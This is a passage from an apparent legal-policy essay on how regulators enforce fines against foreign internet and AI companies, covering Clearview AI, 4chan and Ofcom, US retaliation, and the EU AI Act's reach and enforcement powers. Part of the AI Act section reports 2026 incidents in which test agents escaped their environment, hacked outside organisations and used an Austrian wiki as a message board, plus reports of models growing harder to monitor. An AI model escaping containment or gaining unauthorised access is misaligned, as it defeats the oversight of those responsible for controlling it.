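Exclusion would also protect people less from an AI model than from a company with unreliable accounts. Once a company's shares stop trading in the United States, its accounting poses little risk to ordinary American investors, except those who already hold the shares. But if B banned a chatbot, criminals could still use the model against people there, either from abroad or with downloaded weights.

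## Clearview AI and 4chan: fines that a foreign company will not pay

The threat of delisting worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money, but some internet companies want very little from the countries that regulate them. If a company has nothing the regulator can seize locally, the regulator must ask a court in the company's home state to collect the fine, and that court will almost certainly refuse.

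### Yahoo and the auctions

The French order against Yahoo made this problem famous. In 2000 two French groups, the anti-racism league LICRA and a union of Jewish students, sued the company in Paris because people were selling Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. French law forbids the public display of such objects. Yahoo answered that its servers were in the United States and that it could not tell which users were French. The judge asked three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of French users from their internet addresses, and nearly 90 per cent if it also asked some users to declare their nationality.

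On 20 November 2000 the judge gave Yahoo three months to keep French users away from the auctions, and set a penalty of 100,000 francs, about $13,000, for each day of delay after that. He also ruled that the groups could not collect the penalty from Yahoo's French subsidiary, so they would have needed an American court to enforce it.

Yahoo went to an American court first. In 2001 a trial judge in California declared the French order unenforceable, relying on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. In January 2006 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Yahoo's suit by six votes to five without settling the constitutional question. Three of the six judges in the majority thought American courts had no jurisdiction over the French groups. The other three thought the dispute was premature because the groups had not tried to collect anything.

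By then, Yahoo had banned most Nazi items from its auctions. It announced the ban in January 2001, about six weeks after the order, and said the order was not the reason. Outsiders cannot verify that claim, but the French groups got most of what they wanted without trying to collect the penalty.

### The rule against collecting another state's fines

Courts in Britain, the United States and many other countries will not enforce a foreign country's criminal fines or taxes. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," and courts still follow that rule. English judges extend it to some other claims by which a foreign government asserts its public powers. Most American states have a statute on foreign money judgments that expressly excludes taxes, fines and penalties.

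The rule does not cover compensation owed to victims. In 1892 the US Supreme Court distinguished laws that punish an offence against the public from laws that compensate a private person. Suppose a company in country A runs a chatbot that leaks the medical records of patients in country B. A court in B awards the patients $2 million in compensation, and B's regulator fines the company $5 million. A court in A may well enforce the patients' judgment, but the regulator probably cannot collect the fine there.

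The usual defence of the rule against enforcing foreign fines is that a fine is an act of government power. A court that seized money to pay one would be helping a foreign government exercise that power outside its own territory, and would have to decide which governments deserved such help. But courts already make similar judgments when they refuse to enforce private awards that offend local public policy. The rule also makes it easy for companies to avoid paying by keeping their money in one country and finding their users in others. Governments have shown little interest in abolishing it, probably because each would then have to collect fines under foreign laws it dislikes.

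A government can sometimes avoid the rule by suing as a victim. Denmark's tax authority sued in London for about £1.4 billion from people it accused of fraud. The Court of Appeal let the claim go ahead in 2022 (Monckton Chambers, *Court of Appeal restores £1.4 billion claim in an important judgment*), and the UK Supreme Court agreed the following year, because Denmark was trying to recover stolen money, not to collect a tax. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent damaged a government's computers, that government could sue abroad for the cost of repairs.

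Countries can also agree to enforce each other's fines. Australia and New Zealand do this for some regulatory penalties, and EU members do it for many fines. The United States has no such arrangement with Britain or the EU for the fines described below.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from public websites, converts each face into numbers that describe its features, and keeps the results in a searchable database of tens of billions of images. A police officer uploads a picture of a suspect and receives the most similar faces, with other data about them. Clearview did not ask the people in the photographs for permission, and European regulators fined it for breaking the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, or its British version.

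| Country | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring the first decision | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for continued breaches |

The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes a complaint by the Austrian privacy group noyb, which says Clearview has no establishment in the EU and has not paid its fines. Clearview's lawyers called the Dutch fine unenforceable and argued that EU privacy law does not apply to a company with no office or customers in the EU.

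The GDPR covers some companies with no European office, including those that monitor the behaviour of people in Europe, and British law copies this rule. Clearview appealed in Britain. It argued, among other things, that it sold searches to foreign police and security agencies, and that regulating work so closely tied to foreign governments' functions would offend comity. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction to fine Clearview.

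The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The three judges held that the law's exclusion for matters outside EU competence covers only activities that the member states have reserved to themselves, so a private company is not exempt just because its clients are foreign police. They also held that software that collects and sorts images for possible later use can count as "behavioural monitoring" even if no human watches anyone, and that the law also covers a company whose data processing relates to monitoring by someone else.

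On the tribunal's reading, British privacy law could also apply to other foreign AI developers. A developer could be covered if it processes personal data about people in Britain for a customer abroad who is profiling them, even if neither company has any presence in Britain.

Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the issues for the hearing listed for 19 to 21 October 2026. The company denies that it monitors behaviour. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports its further argument that an order to delete data could end its business. The ICO had ordered it to delete British residents' images, but a photograph seldom shows where its subject lives. A developer ordered to remove one country's data from a trained model would face a similar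 difficulty.

If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the company broke the law and whether the fine was right. The ICO could win on jurisdiction in 2026 and still be years from a final debt, which it would then have trouble collecting in America. But the notices evidently matter to Clearview, which has paid lawyers for years to fight them when it could have ignored them.

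### From the company to its managers

Regulators have also pursued people and organisations they can reach more easily than the company itself. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it said it would investigate whether Clearview's directors were personally liable for knowing about the violations and failing to stop them. It also warned Dutch organisations that they could be fined for using the service. Sweden's privacy regulator had already fined the national police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021 because officers had used Clearview unlawfully, and it did not need an American court to do so.

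On 28 October 2025 noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to bring criminal charges against Clearview and its managers. Some deliberate privacy violations are crimes in Austria, and prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures. noyb says the managers could face prison and personal liability, particularly if they travel to Europe. But a complaint is only a request to prosecute, and Austria would have great difficulty extraditing an American from the United States for conduct that is probably not a crime there.

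American law has cost Clearview more than the European fines have. Clearview is based in the United States, so it could not argue there that it had no presence in the country. People whose faces were in its database sued, many of them under an Illinois law on biometric data. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement giving them a claim to 23 per cent of the company's value, an estimated $52 million.

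### 4chan answers with a hamster

4chan is an anonymous message board run by a company registered in Delaware. It has more than 20 million visitors a month, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, applies to foreign sites with a significant number of British users. It requires them to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and to keep children away from pornography.

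On 14 April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's risk assessment. It later asked for the company's worldwide revenue, because the maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of that revenue, whichever is greater. 4chan supplied neither. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) lists the penalties that followed. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the company £20,000 for failing to provide the information, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. On 19 March 2026 it added £450,000 for the lack of age checks, £50,000 for the missing risk assessment and £20,000 for inadequate terms of service. Daily penalties running to 1 June could bring the total to about £594,000.

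4chan's lawyer responded to the March fine with a picture of a hamster, as City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’* reports. When Ofcom sent payment details later in the year, he sent another, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

The company had also sued Ofcom in Washington on 27 August 2025, together with the operator of another forum, Kiwi Farms. They asked the court to declare the Act unenforceable against them and to order Ofcom to stop enforcing it, according to Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025). Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026. Foreign governments and their agencies are normally immune from civil suits in American courts, and he decided that the exception for commercial activity did not cover Ofcom's regulatory work.

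Contreras wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (quoted in Curcio (2026), *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment, but he added remarks unfavorable to Ofcom, which 4chan's lawyer reproduces at length in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne (2026)). Because 4chan says it has no assets abroad, Ofcom would probably have to collect in the United States. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and they need not enforce foreign penal judgments in any case.

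Those remarks do not bind later judges, but 4chan is in much the same position as Yahoo was in 2006. It could not get a ruling in advance, and it has a strong defence if Ofcom ever sues to collect. An AI developer fined for hiding the results of a weapons test might have a weaker free-speech argument than a message board, though the rule against enforcing foreign penalties would help the developer just as much.

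### Washington takes the companies' side

The American government has also used trade threats rather than leave the matter to its courts. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose taxes, fines or rules burden American technology companies. In August he also threatened to restrict exports of American technology and chips to them. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, so such threats can work. The EU has resisted more, and in December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms.

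American officials have also restricted visas. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would refuse entry to foreign officials who censor Americans. In December, less than three weeks after the fine on X, the State Department barred five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The other four worked for private groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation, so the policy is not limited to officials.

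In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, also warned large technology companies that they might break that law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy a foreign government. The warning is much weaker than a blocking statute, but it could let a company argue that it cannot obey both countries, an argument the London reinsurers lacked in *Hartford Fire*. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) points out that the British Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. Ofcom can therefore reply that a company can comply by applying special controls only to British users.

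Congress has been slower. Since 2010 the SPEECH Act has stopped American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards, but it does not cover regulatory fines. The GRANITE Act, which was before both the House and the Senate in October 2026, and the HOMEFRONT Act, which was before the House, would go much further. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Byrne as saying that either bill would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans sue them. Wyoming legislators have proposed a state version, but foreign governments' immunity is a matter of federal law, so a state cannot remove it.

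If Congress passed such a law, 4chan could sue Ofcom again and perhaps win. 4chan would then have the same trouble collecting that Ofcom has now. A British court would be unlikely to enforce the judgment against a British regulator, so 4chan would have to find property that Ofcom owns in the United States.

The trade threats matter more for most governments. A country that fines an American AI developer risks tariffs on exports from its car makers or farmers, who have nothing to do with the dispute. Even if the developer paid, the fine could cost the country more than it brought in.

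### What an unpaid fine can still do

Ofcom's collection record is poor. Its online safety director, Griffiths, told a House of Lords committee on 6 October 2026 that it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. Two weeks later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told another committee that if foreign courts blocked recovery, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not collect the money.

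Unpaid fines do not always mean that a company is out of reach. Ireland's privacy regulator, which supervises many of the American companies with European headquarters in Dublin, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million. This is largely because a court must confirm each fine before it is payable, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Those companies have assets in Ireland and will have to pay if they lose in court. Griffiths expects large companies to pay Ofcom's fines too, and says Ofcom's early cases mostly concerned small services based overseas. Meta, X and TikTok went to a British court to challenge Ofcom's demands for data and lost, as Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports.

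Regulators also care more about behaviour than about money. A pornography provider had introduced age checks by the time Ofcom fined it £730,000 in September (Ofcom, 2026). Four of the fined sites have blocked British visitors, which meets Ofcom's aim of protecting people in Britain even if the sites never pay. Three were still operating unchanged in October. Byrne, who has an incentive to play down Ofcom's influence, writes that Ofcom sent demands to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. The platforms that responded may not have obeyed the law, but if his figures are right, 4chan's defiance is unusual.

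An unpaid fine can make a company less attractive to investors, buyers and customers. Investors have to consider that the company may never be able to open an office in the fining country, and a buyer with European operations could inherit the dispute. Customers in the country may worry that the regulator will fine them, as happened to the Swedish police. It is hard to measure how much business a company loses this way. Clearview's main customers are American police forces, which have little reason to worry about a Dutch fine.

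Managers may care more about their own liberty than about fines on their company. French prosecutors tried Yahoo's former chief executive over the auctions, but a court acquitted him in 2003. In August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris on suspicion of complicity in crimes committed on the service. A month later Telegram said it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of suspected criminals in response to valid legal requests. But Durov, a French citizen, had flown to France, and an executive who stays in California runs no such risk.

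Blocking is the regulator's strongest remaining power because it depends on companies inside the country. In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a British court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment and advertising firms to stop serving it. At present it can do so only while the site is breaking its duties, so a site that blocks British users can ignore its fine without facing such an order. Griffiths suggested that Parliament allow orders for non-payment alone, and orders that automatically extend to copies of a blocked site. He also wanted an easier test for urgent cases.

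Byrne replies that people can get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. He accepts Britain's authority to impose a block, writing, "The UK has the sovereign right to do that," and adds that 4chan is willing to lose its British users.

4chan can do without British visitors, but an AI developer might not accept losing its British customers so easily. Smith (2026) notes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that ministers can already extend the Online Safety Act to AI-generated illegal content without passing a new Act. If they did, Ofcom could ask a court to stop British payment companies from processing subscriptions to a foreign chatbot. A developer with millions of paying subscribers in Britain would lose that revenue on the day the order took effect, whether or not it paid a fine.

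## The EU AI Act: which foreign developers it covers and what Brussels can do to them

The EU AI Act was written for AI, unlike the law about websites that Ofcom has to apply to it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on the most capable models. The Act applies to some developers with no office, staff or servers in Europe, but it requires much more of developers that supply a model to Europeans than of those whose models' output only ends up there.

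The Act treats models and systems separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose AI model, and ChatGPT, the product people open in a browser, is an AI system. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally, as a bank does when it has a chatbot answer its customers.

### On the market, or only in use

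Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing on the market means first making the product available in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. Point (a) also covers providers that put a system into service in the EU, either by supplying it to its first user or by using it themselves. Point (b) adds deployers located in the EU.

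Bartylla's *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* compares these two points to traditional product safety law. A foreign toy maker that sells in Spain has to meet European toy standards, and a foreign AI developer is in the same position. The idea also resembles *Wood Pulp*, where selling in Europe was enough to bring foreign producers under competition law.

Article 2(1)(c) is new. It covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", even if nobody has sold anything in Europe.

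But point (c) mentions only AI systems. Point (a) mentions both systems and general-purpose models, so the omission is probably deliberate, and Bartylla also concludes that (c) does not cover models. Some authors describe the Act more broadly. *Red Teaming AI Policy*, for example, lists the use of outputs in the EU among the links that can bring "systems and models" under the law, but only in passing. The narrower reading fits the words of the Act better.

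The difference matters because the main safety rules apply to models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, secure those models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of such harm.

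The rules for AI systems mostly address other problems. They ban a few practices, such as social scoring, and require providers to tell people when they are talking to a machine. They also impose duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but the EU has postponed most of those duties to 2027 and 2028.

A developer in Singapore could sell a powerful model everywhere except the EU, and a customer in Serbia could build it into an agent and use it to break into an Austrian power company. Point (a) would not apply because the developer has not placed the model on the EU market. Point (c), the output rule, might cover the agent as a system, but the rules for systems would not require anyone to have tested the model's hacking abilities. The output rule therefore does not impose the Act's safety duties for models, even when a foreign model's output does serious damage in the EU.

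Some models escape those duties even when their developers sell in Europe. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a smaller model can learn many of a larger one's abilities from its answers, and that the computing spent on the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total. The Commission can still classify such a model as posing systemic risk. It cannot do so for a specialised model, such as one that only designs proteins, because the category is limited to general-purpose models.

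### What it means to use an output in Europe

The Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs of its preamble, help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. Recital 22 explains the output rule in point (c) with an outsourcing example. A European company sends data to a contractor abroad, who runs the data through an AI system that would count as high-risk in Europe and sends back only the results. Without the rule, a company could avoid the Act by sending the work overseas.

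The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, but point (c) has no such condition. According to Bartylla, the European Parliament had proposed an intent requirement in the article, and negotiators moved it to the recital. A foreign provider can therefore argue that accidental use doesn't count, but it has to rely on the recital, which has less legal force than the article.

For outsourcing, Bartylla suggests asking whether the contractor would have been placing the system on the EU market if it had supplied the system itself to the European client. If so, the client uses the output in the EU.

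Other cases involve a foreign company that uses AI at its own headquarters to make decisions affecting Europe. For these, Bartylla proposes three tests, in order:

1. If the system controls a physical place, people use its output in that place. Software that cools a data centre in Virginia has its output used in Virginia, even if European hospitals depend on the servers.
2. If another EU law already covers the activity and addresses similar risks, that law's geographical limits decide. When a company in Toronto ranks applicants for a job in Milan, a court would look at EU privacy and employment law.
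3. In the remaining cases, the location of the affected person decides.

Bartylla deliberately puts the affected person last. EU privacy law generally does not apply to a foreign shop that never meant to serve Europeans, even if a few of them find it, and a test based only on who feels the effects would remove that limit. The order makes the rule more predictable, but it requires a separate legal inquiry for each kind of AI.

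The Austrian break-in would probably pass the second test, because a 2013 EU directive requires member states to prosecute attacks on computers in their territory even if the attacker is abroad. The Act would then cover the agent, but it would still require little of the agent's provider.

Bartylla would also limit the rule on proportionality grounds, because the user of an output decides where to use it but the provider bears most of the legal burden. Under this limit, a provider that has done everything reasonable to keep its outputs out of Europe, for example by warning users, would not be liable. No court has yet adopted this limit.

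The Commission took a similar view in its 2026 guidelines on transparency. As Slaughter and May quote them, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not alone trigger" the obligations. The firm calls this the most helpful guidance so far but asks how a provider could prove that a use was unauthorised. Draft guidelines on high-risk systems suggest that a ban in the terms of use may not be enough. A cautious provider might block European internet addresses too, but a user elsewhere could still download a picture and send it to Europe.

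### An API, a download and a picture

**A model sold through an API.** A developer in Toronto sells API access to a recruitment company in Munich. Under recital 97 and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, this counts as placing the model on the EU market, even though the weights never leave Canada. Point (a) applies, so the developer must meet the full set of duties for its model. If the Munich company builds and sells a tool for ranking applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, and its clients are deployers.

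The position is less obvious if the Toronto developer sells only to an app maker in São Paulo, who then sells the app in Germany. Under the 2025 guidelines, the developer is the provider of a model on the EU market unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use there, including use in other companies' products. If it has excluded them, the Brazilian app maker takes over the provider's duties. The developer could try the *InnoLux* argument in competition law, but the guidelines reject that approach for AI.

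A developer that says nothing about Europe is therefore responsible, even if it does not know where its customers sell. This seems reasonable, since adding a clause to a contract is easy, but the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the Court of Justice could reject it.

The Chinese company Tencent has released the weights of several of its Hunyuan models under a licence that does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea and forbids people to use the models' output there. The licence's wording is the clear exclusion that the guidelines ask for, but someone in Lyon can still download the files from a public website in a few minutes. The Commission could argue that a developer who leaves the download open to Europeans has made the model available to them regardless of the licence. The guidelines do not specify what a developer must do beyond writing the exclusion into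 the licence.

If the exclusion works, a start-up in Lyon that ignores it and sells a product built on the model would become the model's provider and have to document training data it has never seen. The Commission could fine the start-up, but Tencent would be outside the Act.

Meta's licence for Llama 4 only partly excludes the EU. It denies people and companies based there the rights to the image-reading models but lets them use products that others have built with those models. Meta would therefore probably remain the provider if an American company sold such a product in Europe.

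Publishing a model's weights does not exempt it from the Act. Article 2(12) exempts many open-source AI systems, but it does not mention models. Separate provisions relieve free and open-source models of some paperwork, unless the models pose systemic risk. Neither those provisions nor the licence would stop a criminal in the EU from using the model for fraud.

Slaughter and May warn that a single output shared in the EU could bring a provider with no European customers under the Act, because people in the EU are arguably using the output. For example, a designer in Mumbai might use an Indian image generator to make a fake photograph of a politician, which a stranger then reposts in Lisbon.

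Bartylla's third test supports the same conclusion, since the people who might mistake the picture for a real one are in Portugal. However, the provider neither intended nor authorised the repost, and the transparency guidelines suggest that such a repost alone does not trigger the duty to mark AI-generated images. If the designer had made the picture for an advertising agency in Lisbon, someone would clearly have intended to use it in the EU. The provider might still rely on Bartylla's proportionality limit if it had told customers not to send its images to Europe. If a different company developed the underlying model, that company has placed nothing on the EU market and falls outside point (c).

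Some developers may find it simpler to follow the European rule everywhere. Slaughter and May report that Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide and links the decision to the Act. They add that running separate versions of a model for each region takes a lot of computing power, so legal caution may not have been the only reason.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and companies use their current models to help build the next ones. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* treats it as an open question whether the Act covers such use.

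The argument for coverage is easiest to make for AI systems. Putting a system into service includes the provider's "own use in the Union", so a developer whose Paris office runs an unreleased coding agent has put that agent into service. If only its California office runs the agent, point (c) could still apply when colleagues in Paris use the code it writes.

Models are harder to cover because the Act has no rule about putting a model into service, so the developer must have placed it on the market. Recital 97 exempts a developer's own model that serves purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. One could infer that the Act covers an internal model that writes much of the code for a product sold in Europe, but a recital is weak support for that inference.

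Article 2 also contains two research exclusions. The first covers models and systems that a developer creates and puts into service for the "sole" purpose of scientific research and development. A company that uses a model to build its next commercial product would struggle to show that research is the model's only purpose. The second covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, but not testing "in real world conditions".

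These clauses became important in 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape. Lawyers cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) think the research exemption puts the tests outside the Act. But people familiar with the matter, cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

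The Commission has a good argument if the developer was already selling the same model in Europe, or went on to do so. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and under the 2025 guidelines a model's life begins with its main training run. If the developer never released the model in Europe, the exclusion for testing seems to apply. That exclusion's exception for real-world tests does not help the Commission much, because the Act defines such a test as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and these agents were supposed to stay inside it.

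### Military and national security uses

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. It also excludes systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. Read literally, this second exclusion might even cover a foreign army's hacking agent that shuts down a European port, although a product safety law would do little against a hostile army.

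The exclusions cover only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so a developer that sells the same chatbot to banks and to a defence ministry remains under the Act for its civilian business. They also refer only to AI systems, so selling a general-purpose model to an army does not exempt the model. A developer that built a model solely for its own government and never offered it in Europe would be outside the rules for models anyway, because it would not have placed the model on the market.

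### What the Commission can demand

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through a department called the AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems.

Before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, a foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Slaughter and May note that the job involves much more than receiving mail. The representative checks that the provider has written the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. If the provider breaks the Act, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why.

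The representative requirement puts at least some of the developer's documents within the Commission's reach, but it does not secure payment of a fine, because the Act lets the Commission fine a model's provider but not the provider's representative. Free and open-source models need no representative unless they pose systemic risk. A foreign provider whose system is covered only because of its output apparently needs none either, since the corresponding duty for high-risk systems begins when the provider offers the system in the EU.

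The Commission's main powers are in four articles. Article 91 lets it request documents and information. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company can be fined if it still doesn't respond.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access the Commission may demand, which can include the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model. Evaluators can ask for everything the provider's own employees can use. They can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't see what they are testing. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings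 Implementing Act*.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission would normally talk to the provider first and can make the provider's promises binding. In an emergency, the new regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and has preliminary grounds to find a violation.

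Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover and could be ruinous for a small laboratory. The Commission can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), so a provider could owe a fine even if its model turned out to be safe.

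### When the provider refuses

Nearly all of the Commission's powers over models are directed at the provider, so they depend on a company that may be on another continent.

| Power | What the Commission can do if the provider refuses |
|---|---|
| Request for information | Get the representative's copy of the documentation and fine the provider |
| Evaluation of the model | Test the public product from outside, or download the weights if the developer has published them |
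| Measures to reduce a risk | Fine the provider or restrict the model, but not change the model itself |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Fine the provider and rely on other authorities to act against products built on the model |
| Fine | Collect from property or bank accounts in the EU through national courts |

A recall works best for a model that the developer hosts, because it cannot reach copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

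The Act has no equivalent of Ofcom's blocking orders for a service whose underlying model is the problem. But EU product safety law, which covers AI systems, lets national authorities order online companies to restrict access to a website if a product on it poses a serious risk and nothing else would work. A foreign chatbot is an AI system, so in principle an authority could use this power to have it blocked.

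The AI Office is supposed to supervise many systems whose provider also developed the model, although Slaughter and May describe the exceptions as untested. The authorities would have to show that the chatbot itself posed a serious risk. Evidence that its underlying model had failed a weapons test might help, but the rules for models and the rules for systems are not automatically linked.

The authorities can also act against companies in Europe that import, distribute or professionally use an AI system. A German software company that has built a foreign model into its product must meet the rules for that product. If the foreign developer withholds technical information the company needs, the company may have to switch to another model. These measures don't require the developer's cooperation, but they affect only organised businesses. Article 2 exempts people who use AI for purely personal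 purposes from a deployer's duties, and criminals will ignore those duties.

Domestic law can restrict what even a cooperative provider shares with the Commission. If the Commission asked the developer in Chengdu for its test results, the developer would need Beijing's permission to hand them over, and the European market may not be valuable enough to make it seek that permission.

### The first four months of enforcement

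The AI Office began with a small staff for its job. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that it had more than 140 employees before its powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. By comparison, the American audit board sent more than thirty people to Hong Kong to inspect two accounting firms. The AI Office can also get outside help. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a panel of 60 independent experts, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September.

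The Commission's enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties for general-purpose models did. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and describes earlier supervision as very cooperative. The requests showed that the AI Office now expected providers to have their documentation ready and a representative in place.

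Euractiv reported that the Commission sent questions about copyright to more than thirty companies. Many of them had not published the required summary of their training data, or had ignored informal enquiries. The Commission sent separate questions about security to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release.

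The Commission did not name the recipients. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that some providers had received no security questions because they were already in close contact with the Commission, so the August list may have omitted some of the most important developers.

The Commission's tone sharpened in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He also said it was high time for providers to get their models under control. He would not say when the incident report had arrived, although the Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

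OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins. The AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Constantin reported in October. In November it asked further questions about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

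Uuk also describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market removal. They pointed out that the Act's strictest duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves. This is a fair criticism of the record so far, since a request for information mostly produces more declarations. The Commission would have to use Article 92 to check them against the model.

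By early December it had not taken that step publicly. Stanciuc reports that it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months is a short time for a new regulator. Both companies have answered, unlike 4chan, so neither case has yet tested what happens when a provider refuses.

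A Chinese developer might provide that test. Virkkunen said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which leaves open whether any were Chinese. Press reports have identified only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both are American companies with large European businesses, and both were already talking to the AI Office. DeepSeek, which dealt very differently with European privacy regulators, would be harder to question.

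## DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its free chatbot was the most popular app in Apple's American store. By the end of the month, privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea had written to the company, which had no representative in either country. DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it. It told the Korean regulator that it had neglected Korean law, then withdrew its app there while it made changes. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) compares the company's dealings with the two regulators. The disputes were about personal data, not dangerous capabilities, but a safety regulator would be dealing with the same company and would have much the same powers.

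### Two days in Italy

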